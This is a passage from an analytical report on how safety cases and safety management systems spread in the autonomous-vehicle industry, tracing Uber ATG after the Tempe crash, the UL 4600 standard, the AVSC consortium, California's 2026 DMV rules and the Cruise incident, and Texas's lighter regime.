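The framework came out four months before the board voted on its findings, so the findings cannot have caused it. But ATG could anticipate them, because it was a party to the investigation and investigators told the company about safety problems as they found them, while it was still making changes. Expecting criticism may well have made the company act faster. That expectation explains the SMS better than the framework, because the investigation focused on safety culture and risk management, and the board never asked Uber for a safety case.

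Outside reviewers recommended an SMS before the board did, and ATG was already working on one six months before the board voted. The investigators may have pressed for it informally, but the formal recommendation came too late to have started the work. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* can therefore mislead when it reports that Uber adopted its SMS following the board's recommendations.

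Pennsylvania's guidance seems a more plausible explanation, since ATG needed somewhere to test. The state published it in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told investigators that the Tempe crash had influenced it significantly. To get a permit, a developer had to confirm that it met 12 safety criteria and submit either its NHTSA self-assessment or a risk mitigation plan. To test above 25 mph, it needed a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. The permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied. Officials, who described the permit as a stamp of approval, sent every application back for more documents or clarification.

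The order of events suggests that Pennsylvania influenced ATG's return to the road. The state issued its guidance first. ATG then produced its self-assessment, which the state would accept as part of an application, and resumed testing at exactly the speed above which stricter conditions began. But ATG put two operators in each car when the state would have allowed one at that speed, so the guidance doesn't explain all of its caution. The guidance doesn't explain the safety case framework either. The state's conditions, as the NTSB sets them out, did not include a safety case, and ATG had already been testing again for seven months when it published the framework. ATG may have hoped the framework would help it win permission for faster driving later, but no document shows this.

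The crash is the best of the three explanations, though its effect was indirect. It led Uber to hire experienced safety managers, who would have known what a safety case was, and to give them their own department. It doesn't explain why they chose a safety case over a longer self-assessment. Nat Beuse, ATG's head of safety, was an early member of the panel for UL 4600, a standard then in preparation. He told Mobility Engineering that ATG could contribute its framework to that work, since it had "already been on this journey for some time". He didn't mention the crash or Pennsylvania. Work on the standard is therefore a plausible reason for the document's form, even if ATG had people to write it because of the crash.

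### Was it reputation repair?

A sceptic would say that Uber published documents because it needed to look careful, and it had reason to. Consumer Reports (2019) accused it of "outrageous safety lapses", and ATG took outside investment in 2019, a few months before the framework appeared. Beuse told Mobility Engineering that the framework was "about building trust". When Uber expanded its safety report in 2020, Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Transport Topics that it was nice of Uber to have "decided this is the right time". He argued that a regulator focused on consumers would have required such reports long before.

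This reading explains Uber's publications better than its operational changes. Most of the changes to the cars and crews were in place in December 2018, before the framework and long before the board's criticism, and several were expensive or embarrassing. Putting a second operator in every car undid the saving Uber had made in 2017. Uber had tested at 45 mph in Tempe but now confined itself to one mile of Pittsburgh at 25 mph. Changing radar frequencies and rewriting the braking logic were unlikely to impress the public, which knew little about either. The changes also closely match what went wrong in Tempe, as one would expect if the crash drove them.

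Some doubt remains about how deep Uber's changes went. The NTSB saw documents showing that ATG now carried out its drug tests, but it had only the company's word that removing the braking delay had caused no extra false alarms. It concluded that the changes in oversight and the SMS plan "begin to address" the deficiencies. Some of the reduction in risk came from ATG driving its cars less and more slowly.

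UL Standards & Engagement, the organisation behind UL 4600, also had a stake in the story of Uber's recovery. Its *UL 4600 Plays Key Role in Uber's Safety Culture* (2021) promoted an article that credited the standard with a key role in Uber's transformation. But the voting draft of UL 4600 appeared in December 2019, a year after Uber introduced its new safety department and two-person crews, so the standard can't have caused those changes, though it may have shaped Uber's later safety case work.

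Uber sold ATG before it had a driverless service to launch, so nobody can tell whether it would have delayed a launch because the safety case was unfinished.

### Other developers

Uber's response is weak evidence of what the rest of the industry did. When the board reported in November 2019, 16 companies had sent NHTSA a self-assessment, while California alone had approved 62 developers for testing with an operator. Even if all 16 were among the 62, about three-quarters of California's permit holders had not filed one. The assessments also varied in quality. Ensar Becic, one of the board's investigators, said that some "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

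At the board's meeting, Sumwalt told the other companies that Uber was now working on an SMS and asked whether they were too. "You do not have to have the crash first," he added, according to Transport Topics.

Other developers' practices depended partly on where they tested. By late 2019 every developer testing in Pennsylvania had two people in its cars, as the state's guidance encouraged, though some may have done so before the crash. Arizona had not changed its rules, and the NTSB pointed out that other companies could still test there just as ATG had on the night of the crash. Industry guidance did not guarantee safe testing either, since SAE, the engineering society, had published guidelines on training and overseeing test operators in March 2015, three years before the crash.

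The clearest sign of wider interest in safety cases is the UL 4600 panel, which included people from Argo AI, Aurora, Intel and Nissan as well as Uber. The panel approved the standard within about two years of the crash, though serving on a committee is the weakest form of adoption.

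## UL 4600 and the industry consortium: who wrote the rules and why

UL 4600, the US standard for judging safety cases, grew out of a guest talk on automated vehicle development at UL Ventures Day on 26 April 2018, 39 days after the Tempe crash. The speaker was Mike Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, which sells safety tools and services to developers. According to Mobility Engineering, Deborah Prince, a standards manager at Underwriters Laboratories, began talking with him afterwards about launching a standard.

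By 28 March 2019 Underwriters Laboratories had a draft of UL 4600 and was assembling a panel to revise it, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). A review draft followed that October, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, and the first edition came out on 1 April 2020.

### The reasons the participants gave

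The crash may have prompted the standard, since the dates fit, but the participants don't make that connection. Mobility Engineering's reporter mentions that Ventures Day came a month after the crash but doesn't quote Wagner or Prince on whether the crash mattered to them. The Underwriters Laboratories (2020) press release doesn't mention the crash, and Prince never named it when she discussed the standard at length on a podcast, Center for Auto Safety's *UL 4600*.

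She gave practical reasons on the podcast. Developers used different technologies and planned to drive in different places, and the field was changing so fast that a committee writing fixed requirements might have had nothing to publish after five years. She also said that government agencies prefer to refer to voluntary standards because these are easier to revise than regulations. The committee took road vehicles as its first example because they mix with so many vulnerable people. The Tempe crash could have prompted that concern, but anyone thinking about driverless cars would have shared it.

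Underwriters Laboratories had little reason to hide a link with the crash. Its standards arm later promoted an article that credited UL 4600 with a part in Uber's recovery from it. The silence is therefore weak evidence that the crash wasn't the main reason. It would help to know whether Underwriters Laboratories invited Wagner before 18 March, but Mobility Engineering doesn't report this. The crash probably made people at the event more receptive to a standard, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

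### What an assessor judges

An assessor applying UL 4600 judges the safety case, not the vehicle. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, a co-founder of Edge Case Research, told Mobility Engineering. The 281-page first edition sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. It also leaves out road testing and the ethics of deciding to release a product.

Under Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the safety case has to cover the vehicle "plus all other support contributing to safety", which for a robotaxi could include the depot and the remote staff. Developers must keep a hazard log, but they can find the hazards by any reasonable method.

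*Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (Wichner, Wishart and colleagues, 2024) quotes UL 4600's definition of a safety case, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". California's drafters used the same three adjectives and could therefore have taken them from UL 4600 instead of from older safety engineering.

Most of UL 4600 is a long list of things a team might overlook. Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which are specific points to address in the safety case. Koopman calls them the "Did you think of that?" items, and they include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on fresh black asphalt.

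Prompts come in four strengths. A developer must address mandatory prompts without exception. It must also address required prompts, but can do so by explaining why one doesn't apply, for instance because its system uses no machine learning. Many of the examples are only highly recommended, and the weakest category is recommended. Prince said the committee had moved some prompts up this scale and a few down as it learned more about the risks.

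She gave an example of why such a list is useful. Koopman used to describe software that was more than 90 percent accurate overall in tests but missed everything yellow, including Pennsylvania's road workers, who wore yellow at the time. A prompt about clothing colour would lead a team to look for that failure.

### One prompt worked through

A driver who hits a cyclist has to stop and may have to call the police, but a driverless car must first detect that it has hit someone. The Center for Auto Safety's member of the UL 4600 committee said on the podcast that a collision and a pothole can shake a car in much the same way, so the designers have to show that the car can tell them apart.

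Suppose that a robotaxi developer meets this problem as a required prompt. It can't reply that the prompt doesn't apply, because no driver is there to feel the bump. With invented details, its safety case might run like this:

- Claim: after hitting a person or another vehicle, the taxi stops and alerts the control room.
- Argument: a motion sensor registers the jolt, and the software checks the last two seconds of camera images for anyone near the car. If it finds someone, it treats the jolt as a collision.
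- Evidence: in 200 test-track runs over potholes and against dummies, the software sorted every jolt correctly.

The assessor starts with the hazard log, which should list an undetected collision, and follows the entry to the test results. She notices that in every run the dummy stood upright in front of the car. Somebody who had already fallen close to the bumper might be out of the cameras' view, and the software would then record the impact as a pothole. The argument therefore depends on an untested assumption. The developer could fit a sensor under the car or program the car to stop after any unexplained jolt. UL 4600 doesn't specify how many further runs would be enough.

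Some assumptions can only be checked once the taxis carry passengers. The standard checks these with safety performance indicators, measurements that show a developer when part of its safety case may be wrong. In an October 2020 presentation, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) of Edge Case Research listed the questions behind the indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the case are true, and whether data from the road look as expected. The robotaxi developer might compare the collisions its cars recorded with the dents its mechanics found. Two unexplained dents in a month would cast doubt on the argument even if nobody had been hurt. The team would then look for the cause and correct the car, the safety case or both.

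### Who checks the safety case

UL 4600 requires both a self-audit and an independent assessment. Prince said an in-house assessor shouldn't come from the engineering department that built the system. Koopman would prefer an outside firm such as TÜV or Lloyd's Register.

Who checks what matters more than who employs the assessor. According to Koopman's answers in Safe Autonomy, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. In the robotaxi example, an assessor could sign off a case in which every claim has evidence attached without having judged whether the motion sensor was good enough.

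A company that passes an assessment receives no certificate or label. The assessment report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the safety case, and the company does not have to announce the result. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room." Outsiders therefore cannot count how many companies conform.

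### The panel and its interests

A panel of 31 experts voted on the first edition after receiving hundreds of comments. Mobility Engineering reports that the panel approved it but gives no tally, so it isn't clear whether any group of members objected. The table combines the members Mobility Engineering names with others that Koopman and Prince mentioned later.

| Interest | Members named |
|---|---|
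| Developers and carmakers | Argo AI, Aurora, Uber, Nissan |
| Suppliers | Intel, Bosch |
| Insurers | Liberty Mutual |
| Government | US Department of Transportation, Pennsylvania Department of Transportation, Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| Safety advocates | Center for Auto Safety |
| Assessment firms | UL, the for-profit company related to Underwriters Laboratories |
| Universities | Carnegie Mellon, where Koopman taught, and others |

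Underwriters Laboratories limits the size of the committee and requires members with a range of interests. By early 2023, more than 200 other stakeholders could propose changes but not vote. Waymo was not on the committee then, according to Prince.

NHTSA rejected mandatory self-assessments on 6 March 2020, partly because developers hadn't agreed on how to evaluate them. Less than four weeks later, a panel that included its parent department, the Department of Transportation, published criteria for evaluating safety cases in UL 4600. The department's involvement was awkward for NHTSA, but the agency could still have argued that the hardest question remained open, because UL 4600 didn't settle how safe a vehicle must be.

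Several people who shaped the standard could also earn money from it. Edge Case Research, which led the drafting with Underwriters Laboratories, provided "tools and services" for autonomy, as The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* notes. In their presentation on UL 4600, Fratrik and Nneji said developers "need products" to collect evidence for a safety case. Ansys, a software company and strategic partner of Edge Case, also had people on the development team, according to its *UL4600 Making the Case*. The for-profit UL sold assessments, though Underwriters Laboratories did not. UL's *Autonomy safety training for engineers developing self-driving technology* also advertises a course on the standard.

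These interests may have influenced the choice of a safety case, which takes expert help to write. They don't explain the rule on assessors, because drafters who mainly wanted to sell assessments would have required an outside assessor.

The panel published a second edition on 15 March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* describes changes covering sensors, object tracking, and passengers getting in and out. The panel also revised the passages on external and independent assessment. A separate group had been writing a standard for trucks, but its members decided that trucks weren't different enough to need their own, and the two groups merged. The third edition, in 2023, added trucking examples.

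### The consortium and its first best practice

Carmakers took a different approach with the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), which SAE founded with Ford, General Motors and Toyota on 3 April 2019. Uber ATG, Daimler, Lyft, Honda and Volkswagen had joined by the end of that year, and Waymo, Zoox and Torc joined in 2023, according to AVSC news items. The announced members all built vehicles, developed automated driving or ran ride services, and none was an insurer, a regulator or a consumer group.

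The AVSC published its first best practice on 12 November 2019, a week before the NTSB voted on the Tempe report. The best practice covered how companies select, train and oversee test drivers, and the AVSC said all its members would support it in their own operations. The subject closely matches what went wrong at Uber, which had joined the consortium by then and knew what the investigators had found.

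This document fits the crash better than anything else UL or the AVSC published. But the AVSC's announcement doesn't mention the crash, and SAE had issued guidelines on test drivers as early as 2015. The consortium may have chosen the subject because its members already had guidelines to build on.

### The safety management report of 2021

On 16 July 2021 the consortium published a document on safety management systems (SMS). Its title calls it an "information report", and its abstract presents an SMS as "one approach" that developers may consider, rather than something members must adopt (AVSC, 2021).

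The abstract traces the idea to aviation, rail and nuclear power and doesn't mention the NTSB, but abstracts rarely contain citations, so the report itself may still cite the board. Its four components are essentially those the NTSB listed in its recommendation to Uber, but federal transport agencies were already using them, so the overlap doesn't show that the report drew on the NTSB.

Wichner and colleagues provide better evidence of outside influence. They write that regulators and accident investigators had pressed companies to adopt an SMS, and that the automated vehicle industry "responded positively to this advocacy". Wichner worked at Waymo, so this is an insider's account, but they wrote it three years after the AVSC report and don't claim to describe how that report was drafted.

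Uber may have brought the idea of a safety management system (SMS) from the NTSB to the consortium. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told Aurora that ATG had promoted the importance of an SMS within the industry, and said this was a large part of why the board graded ATG's response so highly. Only five other highway recommendations had received that grade since 2010. Uber belonged to the AVSC from 2019 and was building its own SMS, so it had the opportunity and a reason to raise the subject there, though no published record shows that it did.

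Proof that an SMS prevents accidents was probably not the deciding factor, because the record from other industries is mixed. Wichner and colleagues report that airline accidents were 44 percent lower in 2015 to 2023 than in 2005 to 2014, before most of the industry had such systems. In American public transit, which also has SMS rules, reportable safety events rose from 389 to 512 per 100 million vehicle miles between 2012 and 2021. Other changes could explain either trend.

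They also criticise the AVSC report for referring to safety culture only in short phrases, as a result the system should produce rather than something managers must work on. That is a notable weakness after what the NTSB found at Uber. An SAE committee has been writing a fuller recommended practice that puts managing safety culture first.

The AVSC returned to safety communication in May 2024 with a 32-page list of core topics. AVSC (2024) sets out what a developer should cover when telling outsiders about the safety of a particular deployment, with reasons and examples. It does not assess the safety case itself, so a developer could address every topic and still have weak evidence.

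### Who claims to use the documents

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* states that manufacturers and taxi companies have created safety cases using parts of UL 4600, but does not name them. Elsewhere, UL Standards & Engagement says that Gatik, which delivers goods for companies such as Walmart and Kroger, uses the standard as the foundation of its safety case framework. This does not establish that Gatik has passed an assessment against the standard.

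Aurora has gone further, though its link to UL 4600 is less explicit. It had a seat on the panel and published a safety case framework. Prince remarked that the framework contained the elements of UL 4600 without saying that Aurora had used the standard. Edge Case Research later audited Aurora's safety case. In a press release that KBEW 98 Country carried, Nat Beuse, who had moved from Uber to Aurora, said that the audit used "leading industry standards". UL 4600 was probably among them, given who did the audit, but the phrase doesn't mean that Aurora met it. The audit was also less independent than it sounds, since Edge Case had led the drafting of UL 4600 and Aurora had helped to approve it.

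Aurora's claim about the AVSC report is more precise. The German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's SMS and found that Aurora had "consistently implemented" the consortium's document, according to Fleet News Daily's *Independent Audit Recognizes Aurora's High Commitment to Self-Driving Safety*. TÜV SÜD had also audited Argo AI's test driver procedures in 2021 against the first AVSC best practice, and outsiders can at least look up what both audits measured.

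Other developers have also brought in outside reviewers. The truck developer Torc has a third party review the framework, the argument and the quality of the evidence for each claim, which goes beyond checking for completeness. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme against "industry best practices and standards". Waymo had published its approach to safety cases in 2023, the year Prince described the company as absent from the UL 4600 committee. A developer could therefore adopt the practice without a seat on the committee, although Waymo's engineers could read the standard for free.

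With these audits, Aurora, Torc and Waymo reach the fourth degree of adoption, outside assessment, for safety cases in general. The audits don't show that any of the three conforms to UL 4600, or that any developer delayed a launch because its safety case fell short of the standard.

### Whether members wrote down what they already did

Companies that help write a voluntary standard have an incentive to choose requirements they already meet. Beuse came close to confirming this with his remark to Mobility Engineering about Uber's head start on safety cases. Uber also took its framework to the AVSC and said it wanted to build on the framework with its peers. TÜV SÜD found that Argo AI met and sometimes exceeded the AVSC's practice on test drivers, which could mean that Argo was careful or that the practice was easy to meet.

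Beuse answered that "anybody who picks up UL 4600 has work to do," including Uber. Koopman's defence rests on the structure of the standard, which lets developers choose their technology but constrains how they argue that it is safe. A developer has to consider each prompt and explain any decision that it doesn't matter for its vehicle.

That defence works better for UL 4600 than for the AVSC. On the UL panel, an insurer and a consumer group could vote on prompts that developers would have preferred to omit, and the committee has since made some of them stricter. The consortium had no such members to push its companies beyond their existing practice. Even for UL 4600, there is little evidence of change. Prince believed the standard had made a difference inside the companies on her committee, but she didn't name a vehicle that a developer had changed because of a prompt.

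## California: from test permits to a required safety case

UL 4600 and the AVSC's best practices are voluntary, but California now requires a safety case by law. Under rules the California DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, a developer must describe its safety case before testing a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat.

### What developers filed before 2026

In 2012, California's legislature ordered the DMV to write rules for the safe operation of autonomous vehicles, with or without a driver. The DMV began in 2014 with rules for testing with a driver on board, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). It added rules for driverless testing and commercial deployment in 2018.

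The 2018 rules required developers to make practical arrangements, but not to argue in writing that their vehicles were safe. A developer that wanted to test without a driver had to give the highway patrol a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the vehicle. The California DMV required an update to this plan at least once a year. A remote operator also had to be available to the police whenever the vehicle was running.

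Disengagement reports became more or less the default way for outsiders to compare developers, because few other figures were available. Every permit holder had to file the reports, and anyone could divide a company's miles by its disengagements and rank it against the others.

The California DMV's April 2025 proposal would have expanded disengagement reports and made them monthly. Nuro, Kodiak, Stack and other developers objected that disengagements were a poor guide to safety, and the DMV says it accepted their argument. Their objections therefore probably ended the reports, though developers also had an interest in ending them because the figures could embarrass them.

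### Cruise had an SMS and a safety case

In its 2022 safety report, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, described both a safety management system (SMS) and a safety case. California required neither at the time, which shows that a developer could adopt them without a state requirement.

Cruise answered to two state agencies with overlapping powers, the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger service. The DMV authorised commercial use of Cruise's cars in San Francisco in 2021. In August 2023 the CPUC approved a large expansion for Cruise and Waymo, although the city had asked it to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Within weeks, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated two crashes, according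 to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. In its suspension order, the DMV said that the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, that Cruise did not mention the second movement, and that the DMV learned of it from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video.

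On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits immediately and with no end date, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Its grounds were that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology and that the company's vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation", as quoted in The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*.

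Cruise then commissioned two outside reviews, which it published in January 2024. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so it pulled over as designed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed the company's conduct, found that Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators. It said they had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interfered and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

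### What a working safety case would have caught

A safety case should expose this kind of engineering failure. UL 4600 calls for a claim that the car can tell when it has hit someone, and that claim would have been true that night, since the car did detect a collision. The missing claim was that the car would never move off while a person might be underneath it. An assessor who checked only that every claim had evidence would have passed the case. To find the gap, someone had to ask what the car would do if it misjudged the location of the impact.

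Cruise's failure with the regulators has less to do with the safety case. A safety management system is supposed to bring bad news to the people who can act on it. The news seems to have travelled quickly inside Cruise, but it did not reach the DMV at their meeting. Cruise had the documents that Uber lacked before the Tempe crash, and it still ran into trouble over its culture.

The Cruise crash shows how little an outsider can infer from the fact that a company has published a framework. Cruise had an SMS and a safety case, and had reached at least the second degree of adoption, but it still lost its permits. One crash doesn't prove that its safety case was bad, since acceptable risk isn't zero risk and this crash began with a human driver.

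### Three permits and the miles between them

The 2026 rules keep three stages: testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment. Companies must describe a safety case starting at the second stage. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe had an operator on board, so even these rules would not have required a safety case for it.

The thresholds of 50,000 miles per testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones have exceptions. The California DMV reduced the threshold to 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles because their routes are simpler. A shuttle between a railway station and a campus might qualify. A truck developer may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase in other states, if the roads, speeds, climate and traffic are comparable and it submits the same reports that California requires for testing within the state. Miles driven before the rules took effect also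 count.

The DMV took the figure for light vehicles from the records of companies that already had driverless permits, and the figure for trucks from mileage in other states. The thresholds are therefore based on what successful applicants had done rather than on a calculation of risk. Kodiak called them arbitrary, and Knight-Swift, a trucking company, thought 500,000 miles was too few.

Under the formula in ISO's 2019 SOTIF text, a developer whose car covers 50,000 miles without a given type of event can be 95 percent confident that such events happen no more often than about once in 16,700 miles. For a truck that covers 500,000 miles without such an event, the figure is about once in 167,000. Those results would be useful for assessing needless hard braking, which might happen that often, but they are almost worthless for fatal crashes, which are far rarer even among human drivers.

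The DMV says it won't rely on the minimum mileage alone, and that the miles give it data to compare with the claims in the developer's safety case.

### What the description must cover

The DMV asks for a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and of the evidence for five elements:

- Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262.
- Safety of the intended function, which is SOTIF under a slightly different name.
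- Artificial intelligence safety, which the DMV explains as risks unique to machine learning. Koopman's software that missed people in yellow would belong here.
- Cybersecurity, which extends beyond the vehicle to communications, back-office logistics and remote assistance, according to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the new rules.
- Operational safety.

The developer must also describe its SMS and give examples of its own past incidents. Requiring these examples is a sensible answer to the Cruise problem, because a company could otherwise copy the four components of an SMS from an aviation manual.

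The department may consult outside experts, who must sign confidentiality agreements, but it doesn't have to, and the developer doesn't have to hire its own assessor. *Public Comment Letter on revised AV Rules*, from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG), a business association, objected that nobody had defined how the state would choose these experts or what qualifications they would need. The objection is fair, because an expert who knows the technology well enough to find a flaw in the argument may well have worked for a competitor or sell services to one.

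### Suspending, restricting and asking questions

The DMV can suspend or revoke a deployment permit for several reasons, including breaches of the rules and a federal order that takes a commercial vehicle out of service. It can act immediately if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard. Two of the DMV's powers closely match what happened at Cruise.

One power lets the department act if a developer, or any of its employees or contractors, submits incorrect or misleading information in the application or in "any other submission to the department". A video played at a meeting would arguably count. The other lets it restrict a developer without shutting it down. In August 2023 the DMV could ask Cruise to halve its fleet. Under the new rules it can impose limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather, according to the California DMV. It must lift them once the developer has fixed the problem.

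The Cruise case explains other changes less well. The DMV's first draft gave developers 72 hours to answer an initial notice about an incident and 10 days to answer a fuller request for information. Developers said this was too little time to investigate properly. The final text requires only a good faith effort to respond within a reasonable time, though the department can still set a shorter deadline in a serious case. The rules also require a vehicle to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but that requirement comes from an older statute, and the disputed Cruise footage showed what happened after the collision.

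The reports on hard braking are limited in a similar way. A developer must report braking only if the vehicle slows by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. If a robotaxi repeatedly brakes for shadows on a 25 mph street in San Francisco, the reports will not include it, although the DMV could still ask about it.

### The safety case between applications

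The California DMV's April 2025 draft would have required developers with a driverless testing permit to send it a new version of their safety case within 10 business days if they made a "material" change. Changing a robotaxi's software so that the car pulls over after a side impact, for example, might have counted. Developers objected that nobody could tell which changes were material, and that proving each claim again would be burdensome. The DMV dropped the requirement.

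A developer now submits the description when it applies for a permit, when it asks for certain changes, or when the DMV requests it. For driverless testing, these changes include adding a new type of road or a new area, or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. A change in how the car behaves after a collision does not clearly count as one of these changes, so the DMV might learn of it only at the next application or after a crash.

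The California DMV removed the word "completed" for a related reason. The draft had required a completed safety case, and commenters pointed out that developers keep revising the document for as long as the system is in use. The DMV accepts this in its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026). Under the two changes, the regulator has a snapshot of a safety case that the developer continues to update.

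### Which comments changed the text

The DMV received 80 written comments on its first draft and heard 30 speakers at a hearing in San Francisco on 10 June 2025. Its replies are the best evidence of who influenced the rules, because the department had to say what it changed and why.

| First draft | Objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly disengagement reports | They count routine and cautious takeovers | Dropped in favour of system failures and vehicles that stop and cannot continue |
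| New safety case version within 10 business days of a material change | Unclear and burdensome | Dropped |
| One-year testing permits | Too much paperwork | Two years, as before |
| Individual permits for remote assistants | They advise the vehicle but do not drive it | Dropped |
| First responder plans revised every quarter | Firefighters would not know which version applied | At least once a year |
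| Trucks must list every local road they will use | Impossible to maintain as a fleet grows | Dropped |
| Heavy trucks largely barred from roads with limits of 25 mph or less | The safety case should decide | Kept, with wider exceptions |
| Fixed mileage thresholds | The safety case is better evidence | Kept |

The DMV made concessions mostly on paperwork and kept its hard limits. On the issues in the last two rows, developers asked the state to give safety cases more weight. Aurora argued that the safety case, unlike mileage, reliably shows whether a system can operate safely. Gatik and Kodiak wanted the safety case to determine which roads a truck may use, and Daimler Truck proposed using it for oversight instead of some of the data reports.

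The comments are good evidence that these companies were comfortable with safety cases by mid-2025. They don't show that the companies valued safety cases for their own sake, since a truck developer would naturally rather make a safety argument for driving on residential streets than be barred from them. They also don't show that the industry asked for a safety case requirement, because the draft the companies were commenting on already had one.

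### Where the DMV says it got the idea

The California DMV states that the core elements reflect best practices established by the AVSC. The dates support this, since the AVSC published its list of core safety topics in May 2024, almost a year before the DMV's first draft. The AVSC's letter to the DMV about the draft cannot be the source of the five elements, because it is dated 30 June 2025, two months after they appeared in the text.

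The DMV had a reason to credit the industry, since developers find it harder to attack a requirement that their own consortium recommended. Still, the DMV's naming of the AVSC is much stronger evidence of influence than shared vocabulary is, and it fits the order of events. The AVSC's influence explains the content of the requirement better than the decision to have one. The AVSC wrote its list to help companies tell outsiders about safety, and the DMV decided to make it a condition of a permit.

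The DMV declined to adopt a particular standard, reasoning that no single overarching standard exists for automated driving and that each developer should explain which standards and methods it used. A developer can therefore build its case on UL 4600, on ISO's standards or on its own methods. This approach is close to the goal-setting regulation that gave rise to safety cases, except that the DMV also imposes fixed mileage requirements and a ban on certain roads.

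The Cruise crash explains the DMV's new enforcement powers better than it explains the safety case requirement. The crash came before both, and one would expect a regulator to toughen its rule on misleading information after such a dispute. But in its final statement, the DMV justifies the safety case by citing industry practice, comments and its statutory power to consult experts, without mentioning any crash. Cruise would also have been an odd argument for requiring a safety case, because it already had one. If the DMV drew a lesson from Cruise, it may have been to keep collecting data and miles in addition to requiring a safety case.

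The 2026 rules also stem partly from Assembly Bill 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill is the basis for the provisions that let emergency officials order driverless vehicles out of an area, and the DMV repeatedly trimmed its draft to match the statute. The DMV does not cite the law as its reason for requiring a safety case.

### How far the state went beyond existing practice

Safety cases spread from developers to the regulator. Uber's 2019 framework and Waymo's 2023 approach came before the DMV proposed its requirement in April 2025, so California's rule cannot have caused them. The rule may lead to later safety cases, especially at companies that would not otherwise have written one, but it is too new to tell.

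In some respects California went well beyond what developers had agreed among themselves. It made the safety case a condition of driverless testing, gave itself the right to show the document to outside experts, and made misleading statements grounds for losing a permit. It also did not let a good safety case replace test miles.

In other respects the California rule requires less than UL 4600, the voluntary standard. It doesn't require an independent assessment, and the DMV receives only a description of the safety case, while a UL 4600 assessor sees all of it. A developer that already followed the standard would probably find the permit form easier than its UL 4600 assessment, except for the examples of past incidents. The main change for that developer is that the DMV now reviews the description and can refuse the permit.

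### The court challenge

Lockridge reported in August 2026 that the DMV was issuing truck permits under the rules despite the Teamsters' lawsuit. The union's California branch had already commented on the draft rules.

The DMV had tried to reduce its legal exposure before it adopted the text. Developers warned that several equipment requirements, such as indicators inside the cabin, intruded on the powers of the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and the department cut those requirements back to what state law already demanded. It also restored a few passages it had deleted without proper notice, including one on the miles trucks must drive in California, and said it might amend them later.

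## Texas: Aurora, Waymo and Tesla under the same light rules

Until 28 May 2026, a company could send a driverless truck or taxi onto a Texas highway without state permission. Aurora, Waymo and Tesla chose Texas for self-driving services. If developers wrote safety cases mainly because of permit rules, those in Texas would have had little reason to write them.

### Five conditions and no permit

Texas legislators passed Senate Bill 2205 in the spring of 2017 with a single vote against it, and it took effect on 1 September that year. Under the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, a vehicle may drive itself on a public highway, with or without a person on board, if it meets five conditions:

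- It is capable of obeying traffic law.
- It has a recording device.
- Its automated driving system complies with federal law and federal vehicle safety standards.
- It has a Texas registration and title.
- It has the amount of liability cover that state law already requires, or self-insurance for the same amount.

The law did not require developers to demonstrate the first condition through an application, test or review. Police could still act on a traffic offence, since the law treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator. But the state might not know which vehicles were automated, because owners did not have to tell it. California, by contrast, required test permits and $5 million of coverage.

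Cities and state agencies could not add rules. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017) describes the bill's purpose as "minimum safety requirements" and notes that it gave no agency new power to make rules. In 2021 the legislature loosened the rules further with House Bill 3026, which exempted purpose-built driverless vehicles from equipment rules that matter only to a human driver, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's list *Current Texas laws*.

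Texas changed its rules with Senate Bill 2807, which took effect on 1 September 2025. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the last of the new rules took effect on 27 February 2026, and companies operating commercially have needed an authorisation since 28 May. Aurora had launched its driverless trucks more than a year before that requirement began. Companies must also file a plan for police and firefighters, as TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) explains. The department can restrict or revoke an authorisation.

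### Aurora made its launch wait for the document

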